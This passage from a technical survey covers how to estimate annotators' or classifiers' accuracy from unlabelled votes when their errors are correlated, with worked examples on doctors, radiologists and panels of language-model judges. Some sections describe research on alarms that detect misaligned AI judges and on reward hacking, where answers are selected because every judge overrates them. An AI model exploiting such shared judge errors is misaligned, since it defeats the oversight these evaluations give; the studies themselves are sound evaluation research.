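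For someone who knows B, one doctor's vote says nothing more about another's. The votes therefore have exactly the distribution that the Dawid–Skene model predicts for independent annotators who are right 90% of the time, with B in place of Y. Any two doctors agree on 82% of patients, and the triplet formula gives each a skill of 0.8. The expectation–maximization algorithm and tensor decomposition lead to the same answer, and no amount of extra data will change it. But a doctor is right either by reporting a correct B or by misreporting a wrong one, so the real accuracy is

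0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Adding doctors makes the majority vote a better and better guide to B, which is still right only 70% of the time:

| Doctors | Majority accuracy implied by the fitted model | Real majority accuracy | Majority accuracy if doctors were right 66% of the time independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 66.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 68.9% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 69.7% | 78.0% |
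| 11 | 99.97% | 70.0% | 86.8% |

When five doctors agree, the fitted model gives their diagnosis a probability of 99.998%, although such diagnoses are right only 70% of the time.

Assuming that the doctors are competent doesn't solve the problem. Every one of them is better than chance, so all the versions of that assumption in the previous sections hold, and the recovered labels are the right way round. If the textbook rule were right for a share β of patients, each doctor's accuracy would be 0.1 + 0.8β, but the distribution of votes would be the same whatever the value of β. Requiring the doctors to beat chance excludes only values of β up to one half, so their accuracy could still be anything from just above 50% to 90%.

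In *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*, Jaffe, Fetaya and colleagues (2015) use a similar structure to model classifiers that share errors. Each classifier depends on the true label only through a hidden variable, which they compare to an unobserved teacher. If all the classifiers share a teacher, that teacher plays the role of B. They note that the Dawid–Skene model is the special case of a single teacher who is always right. The votes can't show whether a single teacher is always right or fallible. A high correlation between two classifiers may therefore show only that both follow the same teacher closely.

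Jurors who have all heard the same evidence are in the doctors' position. Dietrich and List (2004) prove in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way in 70% of trials and guilt is as common as innocence. Then even a unanimous vote by a thousand jurors makes guilt at most 70% likely, so a court that required 95% could never convict. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more cautious jury theorem, in which large groups are more accurate than small ones but still fallible. The accuracy of the doctors' majority follows this pattern, rising from 66% to 70%.

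### What disagreement rules out

Votes do exclude some combinations of error rates, whatever the dependence between annotators. Suppose two annotators answer yes-or-no questions and disagree on a share δ of them. Exactly one of them is wrong on each of those items, and on the rest they are either both right or both wrong. Write e_1 and e_2 for their error rates and e_12 for the share of items that both get wrong. An identity from Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, can then be rearranged as

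e_1 + e_2 = δ + 2e_12

Since e_12 lies between 0 and 1 − δ, the two error rates add up to at least δ and at most 2 − δ.

Two of the doctors disagree on 18% of patients, so their error rates add up to between 0.18 and 1.82. The fitted model's estimate of the sum is 0.20, with both doctors wrong on 1% of patients, but the real sum is 0.68, with both wrong on 25%. From the disagreement rate alone, we know only that their average accuracy is between 9% and 91%. Assuming that both are better than chance raises the lower limit to 50%.

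If two annotators disagree on a fraction δ of items, their error rates can't differ by more than δ. Annotators who almost always agree must therefore be almost equally accurate, but both could be good or both could be bad. With two classes, the sum of their error rates can be at most 2 − δ. With more than two, both annotators can be wrong when they disagree, so the limit rises to 2.

A similar argument works for a larger panel answering yes-or-no questions. If r of the M annotators are outvoted on an item, then either r or M − r of them are wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least the average share of annotators in the minority, and at most one minus that share. Treating the majority vote as the truth gives the lowest possible error rate. In the X-ray data, 145 of the 5,076 individual readings are minority votes, so the readers' average error rate is between 2.9% and 97.1%.

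Adding annotators gives more equations, but never enough to solve for the error rates. For M annotators, Platanios and colleagues count one equation for the agreement rate of each subset of two or more, or 2^M − M − 1 in total. There are 2^M − 1 unknowns, because each annotator has an error rate and each subset of two or more has a rate at which all its members are wrong together.

### Logically possible evaluations

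Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues wrote out exact equations for binary classifiers whose errors are correlated in any way. Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020), in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, say that nobody can solve the full system. For three classifiers, it has 15 unknowns (seven vote frequencies for each true class, plus the prevalence of one class) but only seven observed frequencies. Corrada-Emmanuel's later, general method therefore lists every set of test results consistent with the classifiers' answers, instead of looking for a single solution.

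In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) considers a test with ten questions, each with the correct answer a or b. An *evaluation* states how many questions of each type the test contains and how many of each type a classifier got right. Before anyone sees the classifier's answers, 286 evaluations are possible. Suppose the classifier answers a four times and b six times. Then from zero to four of its a answers could be right, and from zero to six of its b answers, which leaves 5 × 7 = 35 possible evaluations.

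The number of questions whose correct answer is a must equal the number of correct a answers plus the number of wrong b answers. This rules out, for example, an evaluation with three correct a answers, one correct b answer and seven questions whose correct answer is a. The other five b answers would be wrong, so there would have to be eight such questions. The 35 remaining evaluations still include one in which every answer is right and one in which every answer is wrong.

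A second classifier that answers differently narrows the possibilities. Suppose it answers a seven times and b three times. The first classifier can be right on at most four questions of type a, and the second on at most three of type b. If both were right on more than 70% of each type, there would be fewer than 4/0.7 ≈ 5.7 questions of type a and fewer than 3/0.7 ≈ 4.3 of type b, so fewer than ten in total. At least one classifier must therefore be right on at most 70% of at least one type.

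Corrada-Emmanuel uses this reasoning to build a "no-knowledge alarm". The user sets a minimum accuracy for every label, and a program checks each possible composition of the answer key. If no composition allows all the classifiers to meet the minimum, at least one of them must be failing, although the alarm doesn't identify which.

Corrada-Emmanuel's demonstration uses 25 comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers from a benchmark called MT-Bench. Two graders, the language model GPT-4 and a panel of the benchmark's creators, decided whether the first answer was better, the second was better, or the two were tied. The panel gave these verdicts 5, 10 and 10 times, and GPT-4 gave them 4, 18 and 3 times. He reports that the alarm sounds for any standard above 46%, but these counts justify an alarm only for standards above two thirds. If the correct counts were 6, 15 and 4, both graders could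 be right on at least two thirds of the comparisons of each kind. Measured against human experts' votes, GPT-4 recognised only about 14% of the ties, so even a correct alarm may greatly understate the problem.

If two classifiers give identical answers, all 35 evaluations in the ten-question example remain possible for both. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) acknowledge that the alarm can't detect a fault if every classifier fails in the same way. They recommend panels large enough that a few failures are more likely than a failure of the whole panel at once. This helps against individual faults but not against faults learned from a shared textbook, because the doctors would pass a 90% accuracy requirement however many of them there were.

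A researcher can also treat a proposed answer key as one more test taker. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that if the key conflicts with the graders, logic can't show which of them is wrong. If the graders all accept the same mistaken key, there is no conflict to reveal the mistake.

### New data and automated judges

Researchers often have labelled data from one setting and want to know how accurate a classifier will be in another, where they have only unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, its accuracy in the new setting is identifiable only if the probability of each label given each input is also identifiable. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier.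 If the input is a pattern of votes, the unknown probability is the rule q from the earlier proof.

For example, suppose half of the patients in one hospital are ill, and a test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy. The test is right 80% of the time. In a second hospital, where nobody knows who is ill, 42% of patients test positive. There are at least two explanations:

- The test's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, but only 20% of patients are ill. The test is then right 74% of the time. Statisticians call this *label shift*.
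- Each test result means what it did before, so 75% of patients who test positive are ill, as are 12.5% of those who test negative. About 39% of all patients are then ill, and the test is right 82% of the time. This is *covariate shift*.

Even with complete knowledge of the first hospital and unlimited test results from the second, we can't distinguish these two explanations. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method can work for every kind of shift. They offer one that works well on many real datasets, though their proof implies that it must fail on some shifts. It picks a confidence threshold so that the share of original items above it matches the classifier's accuracy on those items. If the classifier is 80% accurate, for example, 80% of the original items are above the threshold. The method then estimates accuracy on the new items from the share of them above the same threshold. Its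 estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves a similar result for panels of language models that score the quality of answers. In its model, each judge's score is the answer's true quality, plus a constant offset for that judge and prompt, plus an error that varies from answer to answer. If h is any function of the answers that averages zero, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged.

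Suppose three judges give answer A scores of 7, 8 and 9, and answer B scores of 4, 5 and 6. One explanation is that A has a quality of 8 and B a quality of 5, and the judges differ only in how generous they are. Another is that B is better, with a quality of 7 to A's 6, but the judges share an error that raises A's scores by two points and lowers B's by two. The judges disagree by the same amount in both cases, so their disagreement can't reveal the shared error.

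Averaging more scores doesn't remove the shared error either. If c is the shared part of the error and u is each judge's own part, and these parts are all independent, the error in the average of J scores has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Adding judges to the panel shrinks the second term but not the first. This is a particular problem for developers who generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one, because they will tend to select answers that all the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab conclude that measuring the shared error requires either an outside measure of quality or assumptions about the structure of the errors.

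*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites this result and proves a counterpart for true-or-false verdicts. Two models each judge a claim and its opposite, exactly one of which is true. If both models accept the first claim and reject the second, they are both right if the first is true and both wrong if the second is true, but their verdicts are the same in either case. A shared error is provable from the verdicts only when both models contradict themselves by accepting both claims.

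### Real dependence is seldom arbitrary

One objection to the general proof is that it allows absurd patterns of error, such as the men with thickened pleura being exactly those whom all three radiologists considered healthy. Platanios and colleagues act on this objection by choosing the error rates that fit the observed agreement rates while keeping the annotators' errors as close to independent as possible.

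On two real datasets, the method's estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. One dataset came from a system that sorts noun phrases into categories such as cities and foods. Some of its classifiers use spelling, such as the ending "burgh", while others use surrounding words, such as "mayor of", so it's plausible that they often make different mistakes. The method would fail completely for the doctors, who all rely on the same textbook. Error rates of 10% fit their agreement rates without any dependence between errors, so the method would return these instead of the true rates of 34%.

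A researcher who makes this reply therefore has to say what the annotators have in common. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four meanings of independence and show that which one applies depends on the network of causes behind the opinions. For example, if two doctors read the same faulty scan, their errors may be independent only given the scan. Models with a few such common causes can sometimes still recover the true labels, but the researcher needs reason to believe the model includes all the important ones.

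The causes of shared errors can be hard to identify even when an answer key exists. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found that all nine language-model judges got 51 out of 1,000 items wrong, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two kinds of automated judge tend to make the same mistakes. Possible reasons include overly literal reading, unstated grading conventions and similar training, but the data can't separate them.

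The researcher also has to say how large the shared errors could be. If there is good reason to believe that the doctors' textbook is right for at least 95% of patients, the doctors' accuracy must be between 86% and 90%. If the textbook could be right for only 70%, the lower limit falls to 66%. A limit on how often two annotators are both wrong is also enough to bound their error rates, but it has to come from something other than the votes. For example, if two annotators' votes differ on 18% of yes-or-no questions and both are wrong on at most 3%, their error rates add up to between 18% and 24%.

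## Can unlabeled votes reveal that annotators are not independent?

The votes on the chest X-rays couldn't show whether the three radiologists made independent errors, because the model has seven parameters and can match all seven free frequencies exactly. A fourth annotator makes a test possible. Four annotators who answer yes or no produce 15 free frequencies, while the Dawid–Skene model has only nine parameters, which leaves six constraints to check against the votes. For M annotators, the number of constraints is 2^M − 2M − 2, which is 20 for five annotators and 1,002 for ten.

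Three annotators' votes can still contradict the model in extreme cases. Suppose two annotators agree on 60% of items. A third sees their answers, copies their answer when they agree and picks one of the two at random when they don't. The third then agrees with each of the others on 80% of items, and the triplet formula gives the third a squared skill of 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.8. Skill can't be greater than 1, so the three can't be independent.

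In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues propose a much stricter test for three classifiers. The model's formula for the prevalence contains a square root, but the true prevalence in a dataset is a ratio of two whole numbers. If the root is irrational, the errors in that dataset must be correlated. The X-ray data fail this test, since the solution implies that 92.18 men have the condition. But radiologists who err independently would almost certainly fail it too, because chance creates small correlations in any finite sample. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the test's practical use.

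### The product check

In the balanced one-coin model, m_ij = a_i a_j for every pair of annotators. There are three ways to split four annotators into two pairs, and each gives the same product, a_1 a_2 a_3 a_4:

m_12 m_34 = m_13 m_24 = m_14 m_23

Suppose the skills are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. If the annotators are independent, all three products are 0.0768. If annotator 4 instead copies every answer from annotator 3, m_34 rises from 0.16 to 1 and the other values stay the same. The first product is then 0.48 × 1 = 0.48, while the other two are still 0.32 × 0.24 = 0.0768.

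This shows that the model is wrong, but not which pair shares errors, because two explanations produce exactly the same votes. Annotators 3 and 4 could always agree because they share errors or because both are always right. In the second case, annotators 1 and 2 would be right only 66% and 62% of the time, and they would have to share errors, since independent annotators with those accuracies would have an m_12 of 0.0768 instead of 0.48.

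Occasional copying is harder to detect. If annotator 4 copies only one answer in ten, m_34 is 0.244 and the first product is 0.117, which is 0.04 more than the others. With 100 items, the standard error of this difference is about 0.05, so the copying would usually go unnoticed. With 1,000 items, the standard error falls to 0.016.

The same equality holds in the full model if we use covariances, because the extra factor 1 − b² appears twice in every product. It gives two of the six checks. Three more come from the third moments of the four trios, which must all imply the same b, and the last comes from the votes of all four annotators together.

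For larger panels, Jaffe and colleagues turn the product check into a score for each pair of classifiers in *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers*. For classifiers i and j, they add up

|r_ij r_kl − r_il r_kj|

over all choices of two other classifiers k and l, where r is the covariance of two classifiers' votes. A high score suggests that i and j share errors. They tried this on data from the DREAM challenge, in which more than 100 classifiers looked for mutations in DNA. The scores highlighted much the same groups of dependent classifiers as a calculation that used the true labels. But the difference is also zero when at least three of the four classifiers depend on the same hidden source, so the method needs a panel with several sources. Their guarantee requires more than three.

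### Comparing trios

Another approach is to apply the triplet formula to every trio and see whether the answers match. When annotator 4 copies annotator 3, the estimated accuracies are:

| Trio | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 90% | 80% | 70% | |
| 1, 2, 4 | 90% | 80% | | 70% |
| 1, 3, 4 | 66% | | 100% | 100% |
| 2, 3, 4 | | 62% | 100% | 100% |

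The trios' estimates clearly differ, but we can't find the true accuracy by taking the most common one. Two of the three trios that include annotator 3 put that annotator's accuracy at 100%, when it is actually 70%.

Classifiers can have correlated errors even when all four trios give exactly the same estimates, contrary to a conjecture by Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues. The earlier example with mild and severe illness shows this when extended to four tests. Because the tests are identical, every trio gives the same estimates and the product check holds. Yet the tests' errors are correlated among ill people, because all four tend to miss mild cases, so every trio overestimates the sensitivity. Only the check on all four tests together fails, because the solution implies that all four are positive for 8.45% of people and the true share is 8.77%.

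When annotators give numbers instead of labels, Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues prove that estimates from different trios can agree even if the annotators' errors are correlated. Suppose four thermometers each have an error variance of 10, and the errors of any two have a covariance of 6. Every trio then gives the same wrong estimate of each thermometer's error variance, 4. The researchers consider such uniform correlations unlikely, but a single cause that affects all the thermometers equally, such as a draught, would produce them.

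In their experiments on three standard datasets, they trained four different algorithms on separate sets of features to make the errors as independent as possible. On the twonorm dataset, the average covariance between two classifiers' errors was close to zero, and the trios' estimates agreed to within about one percentage point and were close to the true accuracies. On spambase, the average covariance was 0.006 for one label and 0.067 for the other. The estimates were good for the first label but inconsistent for the second, as they should be when errors are correlated. The mushroom dataset gave moderately noisy estimates for both labels. The results are encouraging, but Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues chose the runs in which the classifiers came closest to independence, so we don't know how often trios would agree on a wrong answer.

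### Goodness-of-fit tests

Medical statisticians usually test the whole model at once. They fit it to the data, calculate the expected number of people E with each pattern of test results, and compare it with the observed number O:

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E

For four tests, this statistic has six *degrees of freedom*, one for each check. If the model is right and the sample is large, χ² will exceed 12.6 only 5% of the time.

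Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, used simulations to measure how often dependence is detected. In their data, two of the four diagnostic tests had correlated results among ill people, and the tests were otherwise independent. They varied the prevalence, accuracies, sample size and strength of the correlation to create 504 scenarios, with 1,000 datasets for each. The χ² test detected a problem in 67.5% of the fitted models overall, 50.7% with 500 people and 80.7% with 5,000.

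Failing to detect dependence can lead to large errors. The fitted model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two correlated tests by nine percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of cases. The 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only about 18% of the time.

Researchers often try to find the dependent tests by comparing each pair's observed correlation with the correlation the model predicts. In these simulations, this method flagged the correct pair only 12.1% of the time, but flagged the third and fourth tests, which were independent, 64.9% of the time. In one scenario, every test had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The first two tests agreed on 87% of people, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The model fit the higher agreement by overestimating the accuracy of the first two tests and underestimating the accuracy of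 the others. It therefore predicted that the third and fourth tests would agree on only 79% of people, and they looked dependent because they actually agreed on 82%.

This resembles the mistake in the copying example, where annotators 3 and 4 looked perfect. Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the method could work well when the independent tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones, because the model then fitted the independent pair and left the correlated pair's excess agreement unexplained.

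### Models that fit equally well

The checks in this section can prove that the model is wrong, but not that the latent variable is the truth. The doctors who all follow the same fallible textbook pass every check, however many doctors and patients there are.

Researchers who find a poor fit often allow for some dependence between the tests, but there may be several ways to do so. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) shows that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With few tests, measures of fit may not distinguish the right form from the wrong one. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of diagnostic studies for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that telling the forms apart is usually very difficult with ten or fewer tests.

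Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, compare models on the results of six chlamydia tests from 4,583 women. Conditional independence fits badly. It predicts that about 53 women would test positive on all six tests, when 87 did. Two other models come much closer:

- The random-effects model gives each woman a hidden trait, such as the severity of her infection, that affects all her test results.
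- The finite mixture model, proposed by Albert and Dodd, assumes that every test is always right for some women and that the tests make independent errors for the rest.

The random-effects and finite mixture models fit the data about equally well, and both fit much better than conditional independence. Their χ² statistics, calculated from result patterns that occurred more than once, are 48.6 and 48.7, compared with 605 for conditional independence. But the random-effects model implies that a test called GenProbe misses 22% of infections, while the finite mixture implies that it misses 11%.

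The tie is not perfect, because the random-effects model fits better on another common measure, the likelihood-ratio statistic (42 against 76, where lower is better). Neither measure is very reliable here, since 94% of the women tested negative on everything and most of the other patterns of results are rare or absent. In one of Erosheva and Joutard's simulations, 4,000 people took six tests with a true sensitivity of 90%, and the likelihood-ratio statistics were much closer, at 73 and 76. The χ² values were also close, at 61 for the random-effects model and 66 for the finite mixture, but the first model estimated the sensitivity at 93.8% and the second at 87.6%. The random-effects model had generated the data, yet its estimate was still almost four percentage points too high.

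Albert and Dodd advise researchers to report the estimates from several models, even if biological knowledge favours one of them. The range of these estimates gives some idea of how much the answer changes with the assumed dependence, but the true value can lie outside that range.

### What a few verified cases can show

The most striking warning comes from a dataset with an answer key. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, fitted the conditional-independence model to three hearing tests on 666 subjects, then compared the estimates with a definitive measure of hearing impairment:

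| | Fitted model | Definitive measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 54% | 42% |
| Sensitivity, test 1 | 84% | 66% |
| Sensitivity, test 2 | 76% | 62.5% |
| Sensitivity, test 3 | 90% | 75% |
| False-positive rate, test 1 | 13% | 40% |
| False-positive rate, test 2 | 13% | 36% |
| False-positive rate, test 3 | 31% | 54% |

The model's accuracy estimates for all three tests are far too high because it treats all their agreement as a result of accuracy. Pepe and Janes used the definitive measure to test conditional independence directly and decisively rejected it. They could not have detected the problem from the three tests alone.

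Pepe and Janes strongly caution against using latent class analysis with only three tests. They extend the warning to more tests, because the model will still contain assumptions that can't be checked from the data. In the journal version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they call for a clear clinical definition of the disease and biological evidence about why the tests' results might depend on one another.

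Albert and Dodd recommend applying the definitive test to some of the patients, a more direct remedy that they study in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters* (2008). According to the National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, which summarises their work, verifying even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence.

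The hearing data show why a few verified cases can be informative. Of the 666 subjects, 207 failed all three tests. The fitted model gives each of them a 99% probability of being impaired, but only 63% are. If researchers had verified a random 20 of these people, they would have found about 13 with impaired hearing on average, whereas the model predicts almost 20.

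## Which kinds of dependence can be modelled without losing the truth?

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 always give the same answer, annotator 3 votes independently, and all three are right 80% of the time. The first two agree on every item, and each agrees with the third on 68% of items. The triplet formula then gives

a_1² = a_2² = 1 × 0.36 / 0.36 = 1 and a_3² = 0.36 × 0.36 / 1 = 0.13

It therefore estimates that the two copiers are 100% accurate and annotator 3 is 68% accurate. A vote weighted by these estimates gives the copiers' answer with complete certainty, although they are wrong on one item in five.

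Copying can do worse damage. Suppose three independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, a fourth tosses a coin, and a fifth copies the fourth. The Dawid–Skene model can explain their votes in two ways. Its latent variable can be the truth, in which case the last two annotators agree on every item by coincidence, or it can be the coin, in which case the last two are perfect and the first three are guessing. The second explanation makes the votes about 1.7 times as probable per item, so maximum likelihood favours it and produces labels that are right only half the time. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar effect in a real application, where adding copies of a random source raised the independence model's confidence that the source was accurate.

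No method can allow for every form of dependence, so each new model adds one form and assumes the others are absent. If the new model's parameters are known, the best way to combine the votes is usually easy to derive. It is much harder to show that unlabeled votes determine those parameters, or that the latent variable is the truth and not something else the annotators share.

### Correlations between particular pairs

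A researcher who knows that annotator 2 copies annotator 1 can drop annotator 2. In the first example this leaves two annotators, too few for the triplet formula, but with a fourth, independent annotator the formula gives the right accuracies again.

This situation is common in *weak supervision*, where programmers write rules to label data instead of labeling it by hand. One rule might mark a phrase as a company name if it ends in "inc." A *label model* combines the rules' votes into probable labels for training an ordinary classifier. *Multi-Resolution Weak Supervision for Sequential Data* (Sala, Varma and colleagues, 2019) presents a label model for video, where some rules label single frames and others label whole scenes. The user supplies the prior and a graph showing which rules depend on each other. Every rule needs two others that are independent of it and of each other given the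 true label, and connected rules must beat chance on average. If the graph is also right, the votes determine the rules' accuracies and the strengths of their correlations.

Bach and colleagues learn the graph from the votes. Code a rule's vote x_i as +1, −1 or, if it abstains, 0. When the only dependence is between pairs, their model is

P(x, y) ∝ exp(Σ_i θ_i x_i y + Σ_{i<j} θ_ij · [x_i = x_j])

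where the bracket is 1 if the two rules give the same answer and 0 otherwise. A positive θ_ij makes the two rules agree more often, whether they are right or wrong. The second sum is the same for both values of y, so it cancels when we compare them. The best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights θ_i no longer give credit for agreement that the correlations explain.

To find the correlations, the algorithm predicts each rule's votes from the other rules' votes, averaging over the unknown true label. A penalty on the size of the parameters pushes most of the θ_ij to zero, and the algorithm keeps the pairs that remain. Bach and colleagues prove that it finds the exact graph with high probability if the model's form is correct, the real correlations are not too weak and each rule's votes are informative enough. The number of items needed grows only slightly faster than the number of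 rules. In simulations it grew more slowly, and going from 25 to 100 rules required 43% more items.

The method depends on the graph being *sparse*, which means that only a few pairs of annotators are correlated. In the five-annotator example, a model with the truth as its latent variable fits the votes exactly if it includes one correlation, between the coin-tosser and the copier. A model with the coin as its latent variable also fits them exactly if it includes three correlations, one for each pair of good annotators. A preference for fewer correlations therefore selects the truth. But with two good annotators and three who imperfectly follow the same coin, the truth model has three correlations and the coin model has one, so the same preference selects the coin.

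The gains on real data were modest. In an application with 233 rules for finding disease names in medical abstracts, the algorithm found 315 correlated pairs. Modelling these correlations raised the F1 score, which balances missed and false detections, from 66.3 to 68.9. In two applications with fewer rules, the gains were 1.3 and 0.6 points.

### Groups that follow a common source

When many annotators rely on the same source, almost every pair in the group is correlated, so the graph is no longer sparse. Jaffe and colleagues instead give each group one of the hidden "teachers" described earlier and assume the teachers' errors are independent.

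Suppose a teacher is right 80% of the time and each follower independently repeats the teacher's answer 90% of the time. With equally common classes, these are the odds that the followers are right when they all agree:

| Followers who agree | Odds with a common teacher | Odds if they were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 to 1 | 2.8 to 1 |
| 2 | 3.8 to 1 | 8.1 to 1 |
| 5 | 4.0 to 1 | 187 to 1 |

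The odds can't exceed the teacher's own 4 to 1, however many followers agree. A weighted vote can't reproduce this limit because it gives the fifth follower as much influence as the first, so the best rule is nonlinear.

Jaffe and colleagues find the groups by clustering the annotators using the pairwise scores from the previous section, choosing the number of groups that best fits the covariances. They then apply a Dawid–Skene method twice, first within each group to recover the teacher's answers, and then to the teachers' answers to recover the true labels. They acknowledge that the model is not identifiable in general. If a teacher has only one follower, for example, we can't tell from the votes which of the two makes the mistakes. This ambiguity is harmless because only the follower's overall accuracy matters. The serious ambiguity is that the method takes whatever the teachers have in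 common to be the truth, so if they all learned from one textbook, it recovers the textbook's answers.

On three sets of mutation data from the DREAM challenge, the method reduced the average of the two error rates from 2.3% under the independence model to 1.8%, from 1.7% to 1.6%, and from 2.8% to 2.3%. On the first set, giving the independence-based rule the classifiers' exact accuracies left its error at 2.3%, so its excess error came from the rule and not from poor estimates of those accuracies.

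A model of dependence can also have more than one hidden layer. Shaham, Cheng and colleagues (2016), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Unsupervised Ensemble Learning*, use *restricted Boltzmann machines*, networks that connect a layer of observed yes-or-no units to a layer of hidden ones, with no connections within a layer. They prove that a machine with one hidden unit is equivalent to the two-class Dawid–Skene model. For dependent votes, they stack several machines, training each on the hidden units of the one below, until a single unit remains at the top. They choose the size of each layer by a rule of thumb based on the connection weights. Their proof that the method recovers the true probabilities covers only a machine with one hidden unit, and it assumes that training finds the best parameters.

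In a simulation with strongly dependent votes, the stacked network had a balanced accuracy of 88.1%, compared with 82.0% for the Dawid–Skene model, 79.5% for Jaffe and colleagues' method, and 91.4% for the best possible rule. The network also beat the Dawid–Skene model on all three sets of mutation data. But on two of them the rule of thumb gave a single hidden unit, so the small gains there came from a different way of fitting the independence model. On the third it gave 25 hidden units, which were almost uncorrelated given the true label, as they should be. Shaham and colleagues needed the true labels to check this, because nothing in the training makes the top unit represent the true label.

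### A second factor that affects everyone

Developers often use panels of language models to score other models' answers, but the judges may all reward something other than quality, such as length. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) models the scores as depending on quality and on one or more such *confounders*.

The first version of their method handles numerical scores. It starts from the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix, in which an entry is zero if two judges' scores are independent given all the others'. Hidden factors make these zero entries nonzero, but the matrix can still be written as S − L, where S is sparse and contains the direct links between judges, and L has low rank and contains the effects of the hidden factors. The method separates S from L by solving an optimisation problem.

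If the scores follow a normal distribution, third moments add no information, and L determines the hidden factors only up to a rotation. Zhao and colleagues remove this ambiguity by assuming that the factors' effects on the judges are *orthogonal*. For equally noisy judges, this means that the products of each judge's sensitivity to quality and sensitivity to length add up to zero. The assumption is false if every judge rewards both quality and length, because all the products are then positive.

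Small violations of the method's assumptions provably cause only small errors, but a large violation can reverse the ranking of the judges. Suppose four judges reward quality equally, and judges 1 and 2 also reward length just as strongly. Quality, length and each judge's own error are independent and have equal variance. The best weighted average gives judges 1 and 2 a third of the weight of the other two. The leading eigenvector of L, which the method takes to be quality, gives them 1.6 times the weight of the other two, which makes it less accurate than a plain average.

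The method also uses the leading eigenvector to separate quality from confounders. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation in the scores. If length has a stronger effect, the method will measure length instead of quality. When this assumption is in doubt, they suggest using a small set of human ratings instead.

A second version, for yes-or-no judgements and preferences, uses tensor decomposition. If quality is either good or bad and answers are either long or short, there are four hidden classes. Zhao and colleagues use the sparse matrix S to guide how they divide the judges into three groups that are independent given the class. The decomposition then recovers each class's share and average scores. It doesn't show whether "good and long" belongs with "good and short" or with "bad and long", so they again use the leading eigenvector to decide which classes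 are good.

They tested both versions with panels of 11 to 20 language models. On six datasets with numerical scores, the first version's error was 3% to 25% lower than that of the best competing method. The tensor version beat the majority vote on all six classification and preference datasets, and every competing method on five. On one dataset of preferences between answers, it was right 77.9% of the time, against 70.1% for the majority vote and 55.1% for the Dawid–Skene model. Quality therefore seems to have been the strongest shared factor in most of this data, but the researchers needed human labels to find that out.

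They also used altered answers to test how well the first version resisted confounders. Adding a fake citation changed the average judge's score by 0.33 points on a ten-point scale, and their method's score by 0.23. Zhao (2025), in *Quantifying and Exploiting Latent Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that an earlier version was less effective against biases involving gender and fallacies, which may affect the real quality of an answer.

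### When agreement itself depends on the true label

The correlations in Bach and colleagues' model are the same in both classes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, also allow them to differ. The Ising model comes from physics, where it describes interacting magnets. With votes coded as ±1, it gives the probability of a set of votes on an item with true label y as

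P(x | Y = y) ∝ exp(Σ_i h_i^(y) x_i + Σ_{i<j} W_ij^(y) x_i x_j)

The *field* h_i^(y) describes judge i's tendency to vote +1 on items of class y. The *coupling* W_ij^(y) is positive if judges i and j tend to vote alike on such items and negative if they tend to disagree. Setting all the couplings to zero gives the Dawid–Skene model. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of +1 against −1 are

constant + Σ_i (h_i^(+) − h_i^(−)) x_i + Σ_{i<j} (W_ij^(+) − W_ij^(−)) x_i x_j

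If the couplings are the same in both classes, the last sum vanishes, which leaves a weighted vote. Suppose the classes are equally common and two judges, each 80% accurate, are both right on 75% of items and both wrong on 15%. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 75 to 15, or 5 to 1. A rule that assumes independence multiplies their individual odds of 4 to 1 and gets 16 to 1. The Ising model corrects this by giving each vote a weight of 0.80 instead of 1.39.

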